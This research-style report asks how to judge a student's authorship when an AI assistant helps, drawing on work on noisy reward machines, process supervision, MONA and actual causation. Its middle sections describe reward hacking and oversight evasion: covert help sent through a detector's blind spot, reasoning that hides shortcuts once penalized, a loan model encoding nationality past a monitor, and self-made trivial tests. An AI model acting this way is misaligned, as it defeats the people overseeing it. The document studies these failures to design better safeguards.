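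Formally, the labelling function takes the true states before and after the step, which here include what the student knows and intends, but a real detector has only the log. Suppose it reports "student drafts" whenever text arrives through the student's keyboard. It will then report a draft when she retypes a paragraph that the assistant put at the top of her search results, and it will miss a draft that she wrote on paper and photographed.

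The designer could choose an event closer to authorship, such as "the student thinks of her central argument", but that event leaves even fewer traces than typing does. Authorship happens partly in the student's head, and events that are easy to detect tend to be poor evidence of it.

### Detectors that make random mistakes

Even a very accurate detector can leave a lot of doubt. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a case in which a coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time. Only two of the 108 cells in the office have a coffee machine, so false alarms from the other 106 are common. When the sensor goes off, the probability that there really is coffee is

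(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

A detector of ghostwriting would run into the same problem in a class where ghostwriting is rare.

One response is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of a single best guess. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compare three ways for an agent to work out which state the machine is in:

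- *Naive.* The agent takes the detector's best guess at every step as the truth.
- *Independent updating.* The agent keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as fresh evidence.
- *Temporal dependency modelling.* A model predicts the machine state from the whole history so far. In most of the experiments it was a neural network that had learned from examples with the true machine states attached.

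Independent updating fails when errors are correlated. Suppose a mining robot assigns a 30 per cent chance to a cell containing gold. If it digs there twice and treats the two readings as independent, its belief that it has found gold rises to 51 per cent. After k attempts the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which approaches 1. The true probability is still 30 per cent, since the cell either contains gold or doesn't.

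Li and colleagues tested the methods on this mining problem, two grid worlds with images and a simulated robot car, with eight runs each. Robots that used independent updating did dig in the same cell again and again. In a kitchen-cleaning task, they often stayed in the hall while their belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. The car had only a forward-facing camera, and naive agents often reversed through red lights without seeing the colour. Agents that used temporal dependency modelling did about as well as agents with perfect labels in all four environments.

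Another line of work learns the machine as well as coping with the noise. The first version, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), assumes that each sensor has fixed error rates and errs independently of the others. The 2026 version keeps these assumptions in its main experiments and adds continuous environments. Parać and colleagues ran it on six tasks with sensors that were 100, 90 or 80 per cent accurate, mostly with noise on only the first event the task required. It nearly always did about as well as an agent with a hand-built machine. A method that assumed the sensor readings were correct did much worse when there was noise.

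The exception was a task of visiting four places in order, where one especially difficult set of maps lowered performance at 80 per cent accuracy. At that accuracy, agents coped well with up to three places, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. The chance of an error-free record shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, so a two-week essay with hundreds of relevant events would be much harder.

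Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem with repeated readings. In their coffee example, an agent that stays in place and reads the same sensor three times raises its belief from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96 without learning anything new. They report that this made little practical difference in their experiments.

Two other features of the method would matter more for authorship. It assumes that the agent knows for certain whether a finished task was a success, for example from a human supervisor. For the essay, that supervisor would be a teacher who already knows who wrote it. The method also favors small machines, so it can leave out a necessary step that always happens anyway. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, it learns a reward machine that requires reaching the office but not getting coffee. Similarly, if students had drafted every successful essay in the training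 data, and no essay had failed because the student hadn't drafted it, the method could learn a machine that rewards handing in an essay regardless of who drafted it.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong labels. When they flipped 2 per cent of the labels in their grid world, naive agents succeeded 55 and 70 per cent of the time on two tasks, down from 99 and 95. Agents that tracked probabilities and used known constraints, such as which events can occur together, succeeded 79 and 85 per cent of the time. With the image model's labels, these agents did about as well as agents with true labels on 11 of the 12 tasks. The twelfth was to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. The success rate was 53 per cent with the model's labels and 97 per cent with true ones, mainly because the model was bad at recognizing that something was closed.

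So a learner can tolerate a fair amount of error if it knows roughly how the detector errs and the task is short. That doesn't necessarily mean a decent detector of ghostwriting would be good enough too.

### Mistakes that an optimizer can choose

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the assistant can affect which mistakes the detector makes. Suppose the assistant can help covertly through ten channels, such as search results, autocomplete and small rewordings between saved drafts. The detector notices all help through nine of them and none through the tenth. If qᵢ is the share of covert help that goes through channel i, and cᵢ is the probability that the detector catches help there, the share it catches overall is

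q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q₁₀c₁₀

If the assistant spreads its help evenly, every q is 0.1 and the detector catches 90 per cent of it, but the same detector catches nothing if the assistant sends all its help through the tenth channel. The 90 per cent accuracy therefore depends on both the detector and how the assistant behaved during the test.

Tracking probabilities does not solve this. Suppose half of all essays involve covert help, and the detector raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the others. An evaluator who believes the 90 per cent figure and hears no alarm will calculate a probability of covert help of

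(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

If all the help goes through the tenth channel, the correct answer is about 0.51. The evaluator is now confident that most of these essays are the students' own, and is wrong about half of them. Running the detector again will not correct this, because it misses the same help each time.

During training, covert help through the first nine channels gets a reward of 0, while covert help through the tenth gets a reward of 1 whenever the essay is good. Trial and error will then favour the tenth channel, even if the assistant doesn't understand the detector or intend to deceive anyone.

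The experiments on noisy labels mostly leave this pressure out. Li and colleagues trained their agents on the true rewards, so better labels meant a higher return and an agent gained nothing when its detector was wrong. The cars that reversed through red lights received a penalty for it later. With the essay, the detector's output determines the reward, so the assistant can earn more when the detector is wrong. Parac and colleagues did compute rewards from noisy sensors, but in their main experiments the simulator drew the errors at random, and the agent had no weakness to exploit except by reading a sensor repeatedly.

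In two of their environments, Li and colleagues kept retraining the detector on data from the agent's current behaviour. This would expose a new blind spot once the agent began to use it, but it requires true labels, which the simulator supplied. A teacher with a blind spot in the tenth channel could not supply true labels for that channel, so retraining would not fix the problem.

The fall from 90 per cent to nothing is a worst case. If the tenth channel can carry only corrections to commas, an assistant that uses it can contribute little, and the student will still be the author. So an evaluator should worry less about a detector's average accuracy than about how much the assistant could accomplish through the channels the detector covers worst.

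### Paying for a record of the past

A more basic objection is also that a reward machine's reward depends on a present record of the past, not on the past itself.

Ownership of a house illustrates the difference. On a historical theory of property like Nozick's, the rightful owner depends on the whole chain of sales, gifts and inheritances that led to the present. Nobody can re-examine that chain each time a house changes hands, so countries keep land registers. Suppose we train an AI system to respect ownership, using examples in which the register is correct. The rules "respect the rightful owner" and "respect whoever is in the register" both fit every example. A system that learned the second rule could decide that it can make someone the owner of a house by changing the entry.

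The machine state serves as the register. State u₁ is supposed to mean that the student drafted first, but the computer stores only a value that some program wrote. An assistant could get the machine into u₁ by waiting for the student to draft. It could also ask her to type one sentence, which the detector counts as a draft, and then write the rest itself. If it had access to the files, it could backdate a draft or overwrite the stored value.

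None of this can happen in the formal definition, where the assistant's actions change the environment and only the labelling function can change the machine state. If the labelling function is always right, the machine state is a function of the true history, and the machine rewards the past as far as its list of events describes it. The objection therefore applies to real implementations, where the detector is fallible and the stored value is part of the environment that the assistant acts on.

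Records can still be useful. Land registers work well in many countries, even though anyone could profit from a false entry, because forgery is hard and risky and because a person with a better claim can take old deeds and witnesses to court and have the register corrected. Such a correction requires evidence from outside the register. For the essay, that evidence would have to be something the assistant could not have shaped, such as notes the student made on paper before she opened the editor.

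## Judging each step instead of the result

An assistant gains from covert help when its reward depends on the quality of the finished essay. A designer can try to remove this incentive with *process-based evaluation*, which scores the steps a system takes regardless of their result. If the teacher scores each hint and comment when the assistant gives it and ignores the finished essay, the assistant gains nothing by covertly improving the essay.

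### The case for supervising process

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organization Ought, is a well-known defence of this approach. People often trust a result because they understand how it will come about, even if they haven't seen similar attempts succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Ought wants to build AI systems the same way. The designer divides a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and people demonstrate or judge each short task. For a review of medical studies, the system would clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each one is a randomized trial with a low risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarize the rest.

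Ought gives two reasons for judging each step instead of the result. First, results are sometimes unavailable, as with the effects of a policy over thirty years. Second, any measure of results is a proxy, which cannot fully separate things that are good from things that only seem good. Ought expects that a capable system will eventually compromise a sensor if that is an easier way to score well than doing the work.

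Both reasons apply to the essay. Since authorship doesn't show in the finished file, the teacher has to judge the route in any case.

Ought also recognizes why judging each step might lose out to judging the result. Training a whole system on its final score can almost always raise that score, but the system's parts then stop having distinct meanings. Image recognition and language processing both started with structured systems, which were later replaced by end-to-end training.

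Steven Byrnes raises a more basic objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. People can read each step but not the computation that produced it, so calling the system process-based is "almost a shell game". Suppose the assistant comments that the student's second paragraph needs more evidence. The teacher can approve the comment, but can't see whether the assistant chose that paragraph because it was weak or because fixing it would lead the student towards a thesis the assistant had already picked. Smaller steps would help, but each would still have some hidden computation behind it.

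### Right answers from wrong steps

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems, where a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on grade-school word problems. They measured the final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and the reasoning error, which is the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

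Some of the systems used a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict whether an answer or a step is correct. They used it to help choose among 96 attempts at each problem. Systems without one took the most common answer.

| Feedback | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human step-by-step solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only, with a reward model for answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
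| Human solutions, with a reward model for answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, with a reward model for steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Feedback on answers alone led to almost as many right answers as human solutions did, but many more of its right answers came with faulty reasoning. The reasoning figures are noisy. The annotators checked 200 problems per system, and the 3.5 per cent in the last row would be 0.5 per cent if both annotators had to find a mistake, or 6.5 per cent if only one did.

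The reward model for answers was surprisingly decent at judging steps. Its predictions agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. When Uesato and colleagues used it to train a system by reinforcement learning, the system's reasoning error was 3.4 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent using the reward model for steps. They caution that this may be specific to their set of problems. A plausible explanation is that a wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model has to learn something about good steps to predict good results.

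This shortcut doesn't work for authorship, because ghostwriting often makes an essay better. A model that learned to predict good essays would tend to give ghostwriting higher scores, so the teacher would need labels for the steps themselves.

Such labels are expensive, but they can help a reward model pick out correct solutions. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used competition problems and about 800,000 human labels of single steps. Their reward model trained on step labels picked out a correct solution to 78.2 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the one trained on final answers.

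Even so, reward models for steps have not become the standard way to train reasoning. In its January 2025 report on the model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct, and it warned that a model being trained would learn to game a learned judge. It rewarded R1's reasoning mainly for correct final answers, much as Ought had feared. DeepSeek still thought reward models for steps were useful for ranking finished solutions.

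### A penalty on written reasoning

Scoring a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, can also backfire. If a developer penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut in this text, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, the model will probably mention shortcuts less often.

The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut still helps it score well, it loses less by no longer mentioning it, and someone who read only the reasoning might conclude that the penalty was working. The same could happen with the essay assistant if the teacher rewarded good essays and took off points for chat messages that suggest a thesis. The chat would contain fewer suggestions, but the assistant might move them to the search results.

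Google's policy is to avoid this kind of training. Its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, states that Google does not use the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal. Such a policy can be hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview against the model's own written reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes.

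Written reasoning can leave things out even when nobody penalizes it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which researchers slipped hints about the answers into exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Written reasoning can also contain phrases that happened to accompany high reward during training but serve no purpose for the model, which *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls "vestigial".

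Seeing a full explanation can make an evaluator worse at catching violations. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model checked the records of another for violations. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the reasoning. Exame notes that nobody has explained the difference, and that in other tests the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would have missed. So evaluators shouldn't ignore reasoning, but a teacher who gets a persuasive account of why each hint was harmless may not have learned more about the hints.

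### MONA

Penalizing a model's written reasoning doesn't remove the reward that a hidden shortcut can earn. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) is meant to remove that reward when the shortcut takes several steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. Single-step hacking takes only one bad action, while multi-step hacking needs at least two steps together, as when an early step weakens the check on a later one.

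Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of discounted later rewards

MONA drops the later rewards and puts an approval score in their place:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system is called "myopic" because it looks only one step ahead. All its foresight has to come from the evaluator, who must give the approval without seeing what the action leads to.

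Suppose that on Monday the assistant can either comment on the student's outline or covertly plant an argument in her search results. The teacher approves of the comment and gives it 2, but does not see the planting, so it gets 0. On Friday the assistant receives a reward for the essay's quality, 6 if it commented and 10 if it planted the argument. Under ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, the assistant learns to plant the argument, because the rewards add up to 0 + 10 = 10, compared with 2 + 6 = 8 for commenting. Under MONA, only Monday's reward counts toward Monday's choice, so the assistant learns to comment, which earns 2 instead of 0.

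This improves on a detector with a blind spot because the teacher didn't have to notice the planting, or even know it was possible. The planting went unrewarded because it earned no approval and Friday's reward could not count toward Monday's actions. A covert rewording on Friday, just before the student hands in the essay, would still earn a reward. To prevent that, the designer has to leave the essay's quality out of the reward altogether.

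MONA fails if the bad step looks good at the time. If the teacher mistakes the planted result for an excellent source that the assistant has found, it might get an approval of 3 and score higher than the comment. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not address single-step hacking, and that the system still has an incentive to influence the evaluator's opinion of the current step. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model that is eager to help for other reasons might still plant the argument.

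### What MONA did in three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments they designed to allow multi-step hacking. Two of the environments had two steps and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In these two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first step.

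- *Writing tests, then code.* The model turned a description of a programming problem into ten test cases, which earned a reward for being valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, for example tests that all had the same answer. It scored high on these and badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests and better on the good ones.
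- *Deciding on loans.* The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality did so every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor, yet made better decisions than anyone could without knowing the nationality. MONA did about as well as is possible without it.
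- *Pushing boxes.* A simple agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The loan model had encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. A Welsh woman and an English woman had the same income, expenses and job, but the model described the English woman's finances more doubtfully and then rejected her. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing the nationality on an application and leaving everything else the same. The decisions got worse with ordinary reinforcement learning but not with MONA. Reading the summaries would have been a much weaker test, since no single phrase reveals the encoding.

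In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hid its use of nationality. The researchers suspect that the model was disinclined to mention nationality from the start. The loan task therefore shows that a reward for the result can lead a model to use a hidden route with or without a penalty, but it doesn't show that a penalty causes the hiding.

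These environments are deliberately simple, and in the programming task the researchers had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. The experiments show that the mechanism works as intended, but they provide little evidence about how often a real assistant would find a multi-step hack.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA's rule against looking at results is easy to break by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which they showed each summary to a separate, fixed model and based the summary's approval on a score of that model's decision. Using a fixed model prevented the system in training from coordinating with its later self, but the system soon learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model would decide by nationality without detecting the bias.

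The student could easily end up in the position of the fixed model. Suppose the school finds which kinds of comments have led to the best essays and bases the teacher's approval on that. The assistant then gains from any comment that improves the essay, including one whose wording subtly gives the student the argument. She may adopt it without noticing and feel that she thought of it herself.

So the approval has to come from the teacher's own judgement of whether the comment is a good idea. This judgement need not be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the box-pushing task, the agent sometimes needed to plan a few steps ahead to finish. Even with large errors, some planning distance let it do well without blocking the camera.

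### What a designer gives up

A MONA system almost by definition earns less reward than one that can plan for results. In the programming and loan tasks, this didn't matter because the extra reward came from hacking. But some strategies that people don't understand are good ones. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An evaluator would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems whose plans people can't check, and they don't recommend MONA for current ones.

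Byrnes thinks that judging each step could keep a system from getting anything significant done. He mainly criticizes Holden Karnofsky's version, in which the AI thinks in isolation, proposes a step, and sometimes has an auditor judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Byrnes agrees that this avoids rewarding harmful actions that nobody noticed. But the auditor lacks the knowledge the AI has built up during the project. If an AI designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel, the auditor can't tell whether this is the one question that matters or one of a million that merely sound reasonable.

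Proposals to gather information are even harder to judge. An AI might ask to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can check whether an expert would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. Byrnes adds that his view rests on particular expectations about how advanced AI will work and may not hold for language models.

For the essay, losing brilliant but incomprehensible moves seems a minor drawback, because a hint that improves the essay in a way no teacher could foresee is suspicious. The lack of context is more serious. A teacher who judges one chat message from the ninth day may not have read the forty before it, and whether the message is harmless depends on them.

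### The assistant's steps and the student's

Process-based evaluation judges the optimizer's steps, so it can be wrong about authorship, which depends on the person's steps. The assistant may pass even though the student's brother wrote her essay. It may also fail for offering her a complete draft, even though she deleted it unread and wrote her own.

If a teacher tries to close the gap by scoring the student's steps and rewarding the assistant for them, for instance whenever the student drafts a paragraph, the teacher is still judging the assistant by a result, namely the student's drafting. The assistant then has a reason to get her to draft by any means available, such as using the search box to give her sentences to type.

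A more modest and probably wiser requirement is only that the assistant not take the student's authorship away. The teacher then has to judge how each of the assistant's steps affects the student's share of the work. This is easy for some steps, such as correcting a spelling mistake or pointing out that a claim has no evidence, which are both fine. The question "Have you looked at the railway timetables?" is harder to judge. Some historians have argued that rigid mobilization plans, built around train schedules, helped turn the crisis of 1914 into a war. The question reminds a student who has already written two pages on mobilization to check a detail, but it gives a thesis to one who has read nothing about it. The teacher therefore has to approve the same question in the first case and reject it in the second.

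It also matters what she does next. Say the teacher values a hint at 2 if the student develops the idea herself and at −5 if she copies it, with silence at 0. If she has a 20 per cent chance of copying, the hint is worth

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6

and the teacher should approve it. For a student who has copied most of her earlier hints, the chance might be 60 per cent, and the value is

0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.2

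Under MONA, the teacher may judge a hint by what the student did with earlier hints, but can't wait to see what the student does with this one. If the student copies it, the assistant keeps its approval, and the teacher can only approve less help from the next step on. This restriction is awkward when the good being pursued consists partly in the student's response, but lifting it would give the assistant a reason to manage that response.

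Twenty hints that each deserve approval might also add up to the whole argument, so the teacher needs a memory of past help, such as the bit that records whether the assistant has already helped once. MONA allows this because approval can depend on anything that has already happened. It also makes the memory somewhat safer, since the assistant gains nothing now from arranging for a favourable entry later. Help that left no trace in the log will still be missing from the memory. MONA removes a reason for giving such help but provides no way to find it.

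### Rules in prose

No teacher could write an approval score for every possible hint to every possible student. Developers increasingly state what they want in ordinary language instead. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Human agency is now one of its five values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and care.

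A principle of this kind can cover the timetables, the spelling mistake and cases nobody has thought of. It can also take account of what the person wants, which a fixed penalty on typing cannot. But if the student asks for a finished essay, faithfulness to her intent favours writing it, while concern for her agency may favour giving her an outline. OpenAI makes faithfulness the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, so without other instructions she might well get the essay. A school that cares about authorship would have to add its own instructions.

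A developer who trains a model on such a principle needs a person or another model to judge whether its replies follow the principle. Like any other evaluator with a log, that judge reads the replies and perhaps the surrounding conversation. Even a judge who believes firmly in human agency can't assess the reply "Have you looked at the railway timetables?" without finding out what the student had read by then.

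## Why two identical histories can differ in authorship

Suppose a teacher could see the entire history, including every search result the student read and every thought she had. Some people think even this would not settle whether she was the author, because authorship also depends on what *would* have happened if she had acted differently. If they are right, two histories can match in every detail and still differ in authorship, and no score computed from the actual history alone can reflect the difference.

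### A gift of $250

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives an example in which a very powerful AI wants a man to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that he will earn $999,750 if left alone. It gives him $250 and leaves, and he earns $999,750 as predicted. The example raises the question of how much of this he did by his own strength.

Yudkowsky presents a debate between two answers. The first, which we can call the *share view*, is that the man made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed the rest. The second, the *dependence view*, is that his efforts made no difference, because if he had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have foreseen it and given him the whole million.

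The disagreement comes from the rule behind the gift. Let e be the amount the man earns.

- *Flat gift.* The AI gives $250 whatever he earns, so he ends up with e + 250.
- *Guarantee.* The AI makes up any shortfall below a million, so he ends up with the larger of e and 1,000,000.

| He earns | Final sum with the flat gift | Final sum with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 |
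| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,250 | $1,200,000 |

He actually earns $999,750, and in that row the two rules produce the same events. But if he had earned one more dollar, his final sum would have been a dollar higher under the flat gift and unchanged under the guarantee.

Defenders of the share view can reply that the AI has already left, so if the man stopped working now, he would end up with $250. Defenders of the dependence view can answer with Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave behind an open one containing a smaller sum. People who take only the closed box often reason as if their choice determined what the predictor did earlier. The man can reason about the AI's forecast in the same way.

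We can avoid taking a side on Newcomb's problem by having the AI pay at the end of the year instead. Under either rule the man earns $999,750 and then receives $250, so the two histories are still identical. But under the guarantee, the payment now depends on what he actually earned, so he would clearly have had the same million without working.

On the dependence view, the size of a gift does not by itself make it interference. If the AI gave the man a flat $1,000,000 and he then earned $999,750, he would have earned only about 50 per cent of his total. But working would still leave him $999,750 better off than doing nothing, so on the dependence view this AI interferes less than one that tops him up with $250. The verdict changes if the AI gave him the million because it wanted him to end up with exactly $1,999,750.

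On the share view, this is scary because the value of the man's success now depends on how the AI reasoned, even when its actions are the same, and it is unclear how a helpful AI could satisfy a preference like that. Yudkowsky ends with the dependence view's reply that if we want a cure for cancer, we don't care who finds it, but sometimes we do care how a goal is reached, and then a helper has to respect that. The AI's reasoning also tends to show in what it does, since an AI that wasn't topping the man up to a million would be unlikely to have chosen exactly $250.

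The essay may contain no such trace. Suppose a student has one of two assistants. The *proofreader* only ever corrects commas. The *guarantor* also corrects commas, but would rewrite the essay the night before the deadline if the student's draft were poor. The student doesn't know either rule and writes a good draft, so either assistant would correct the same three commas.

Her ignorance matters because a secret guarantee might change nothing that anyone does. Yudkowsky also discusses help that people rely on so much that they stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. That damage shows in their behavior, so a score on histories can register it.

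### The intervener who never acts

A famous argument against the principle of alternative possibilities supports the opposite conclusion. Under this principle, people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), we can naturally read excuses such as "I had no choice" as appeals to this principle.

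Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to do something. Black prefers not to reveal himself, so he waits to see what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it by a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never acts.

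Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be quite unreasonable to excuse him, or to withhold praise if he did something good, because Black's readiness played no part in leading him to act. Everything happened "just as it would have happened without Black's presence". Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place, and the guarantor is such a machine. By the same reasoning, the student is as much the author with the guarantor in the background as with the proofreader.

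The last row of the money table has the same structure. A man who earns $1,200,000 under the guarantee receives nothing from the AI. On the dependence view, only $200,000 of his final sum depended on his work. That is hard to accept as a measure of what he achieved, because he earned the whole sum.

Philosophers have objected to Frankfurt's argument in several ways, but two common objections do little to weaken its use for essays. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls one of them the flicker of freedom response. According to this objection, Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have avoided giving that sign, so he had at least a minimal alternative.

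The student had a substantial alternative. If she had written a poor draft, the final essay would have been the guarantor's. So it is up to her whether the good essay is one she wrote, even though there will be a good essay either way. In Sen's terms, the comprehensive outcome depends on her even though the culmination outcome does not. This weakens the case against her authorship, but it can't define authorship, because it assumes that we can already tell which essays she wrote.

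Another objection is about how Black could know what Jones will decide. David Widerker and Robert Kane argued that examples like Frankfurt's are fundamentally flawed, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example meant to avoid their objections. The guarantor doesn't have this problem, since it can read the finished draft before deciding whether to rewrite it.

The example does face a more general doubt, because it draws out an intuition without proving it correct. Vihvelin holds in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that such stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Likewise, someone sure that authorship requires making a difference could hear about the guarantor and conclude that the student is not fully the author.

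### But-for causes and backup causes

Frankfurt's argument relies on the idea that Black played no part in what happened, which is hard to square with the simplest theory of causation. On that theory, one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened *but for* the first. The student's draft passes this test with the proofreader, because there would have been no good essay without the draft, but fails with the guarantor, which would have written a good essay itself. The guarantor can't be the cause either, since it only corrected commas, so the but-for test seems to leave the good essay without a cause.

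Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a family of definitions to handle such backup causes. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes them as by far the most influential accounts of *actual causation*, which is the causation of one particular event by another. They still test for dependence, but they allow us to hold some other facts fixed at what they actually were. In the most recent version, from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

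- X = x and the outcome both actually happened;
- there is a set of other variables W (possibly empty) such that, if we hold W at its actual values and change X, the outcome no longer happens;
- no smaller part of X = x would do, which matters only when X combines several variables.

The condition on W does the main work. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) describes it as counterfactual dependence with W held at its actual values. For the guarantor we need three variables:

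- D is 1 if the student writes a good draft, and 0 otherwise.
- R is 1 if the guarantor rewrites the essay. It does so only if the draft is poor, so R = 1 − D.
- E is 1 if the final essay is good, so E is the larger of D and R.

In the actual history, D = 1, R = 0 and E = 1. If we change D to 0 and let the guarantor respond, R becomes 1 and the essay is still good. But if we hold R at its actual value of 0 and change D to 0, E becomes 0. So the student's draft is an actual cause of the good essay.

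Holding R fixed follows the same reasoning as the share view, on which the AI has given its $250 and left. It also makes the evaluator's job easier, because reaching this verdict requires knowing what would have become of the essay with neither a draft nor a rewrite, but not what the guarantor would have done about a poor draft.

The definition can also handle a system that actually swaps in its own essay even though the student's draft is good, but only if we choose the right variables. If we include only the good draft, the swap and the good final essay, the definition doesn't distinguish the draft from the swap, since neither is a cause alone but the two together are. We therefore add variables for whose text the teacher receives. If we hold fixed that the teacher does not receive the student's text and undo the swap, there is no good final essay, so the swap is a cause. Nothing we could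 hold fixed would make the student's draft a cause.

| What the assistant does | Would the essay have been good without her draft? | Is her draft an actual cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects commas and would never do more | No | Yes |
| Corrects commas but would have rewritten a poor draft | Yes | Yes |
| Swaps in its own essay | Yes | No |

The but-for test groups the guarantor with the assistant that swaps the essay, while actual causation groups it with the proofreader. The second grouping seems closer to how most people would judge the student's work.

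The theory of actual causation is not settled. Halpern and Pearl published a definition and then updated it, Halpern later published a stricter one, and dozens of papers have tried to improve on their work. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* sets out twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern says that ideally he would prove one version right, but in practice people judge the definitions by how well they fit examples.

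Being an actual cause is also not enough for authorship. A student who types "write my essay" is an actual cause of the essay she gets, and she passes the but-for test. Dependence isn't enough either. If an AI gave a man any sum he named, his wealth would depend entirely on him, but he wouldn't have earned any of it.

### Achieving and steering

Whether unused power to intervene diminishes authorship may depend on which of the two goods from the start of this report is at issue, an achievement or a life that a person has steered.

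Frankfurt's side seems right about achievements. A helicopter might follow a climber up Everest, ready to carry her to the summit if she tired. If she doesn't tire and climbs every step, few people would deny that she climbed the mountain. If unused help did diminish achievements, people whose parents would have helped them if needed would have achieved less than they think, even if they never used that help.

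John Martin Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that responsibility need not require control, even if determinism would rule out responsibility for some other reason. In later work with Mark Ravizza, he described a driving-school car with dual controls. The learner turns right, but if she hadn't, the instructor would have made the car turn right. The learner guides the car, but she has no control over whether it turns right.

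A person could be in the learner's position all her life. Suppose a guarantor watches over her career, her friendships and her opinions, and would correct any departure from a plan it considers good for her. By luck she never departs from it. Each of her decisions is her own in Frankfurt's sense, but it is odd to say that she determined how her life went. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, similarly argue that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

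The dependence view is therefore more convincing when the value at stake is control over one's life than when it is having done something difficult. A teacher who cares only whether the student wrote this essay can mostly ignore what the guarantor would have done, but the designer of an assistant that will advise someone for forty years has to take it into account.

### Tasks about what could have happened

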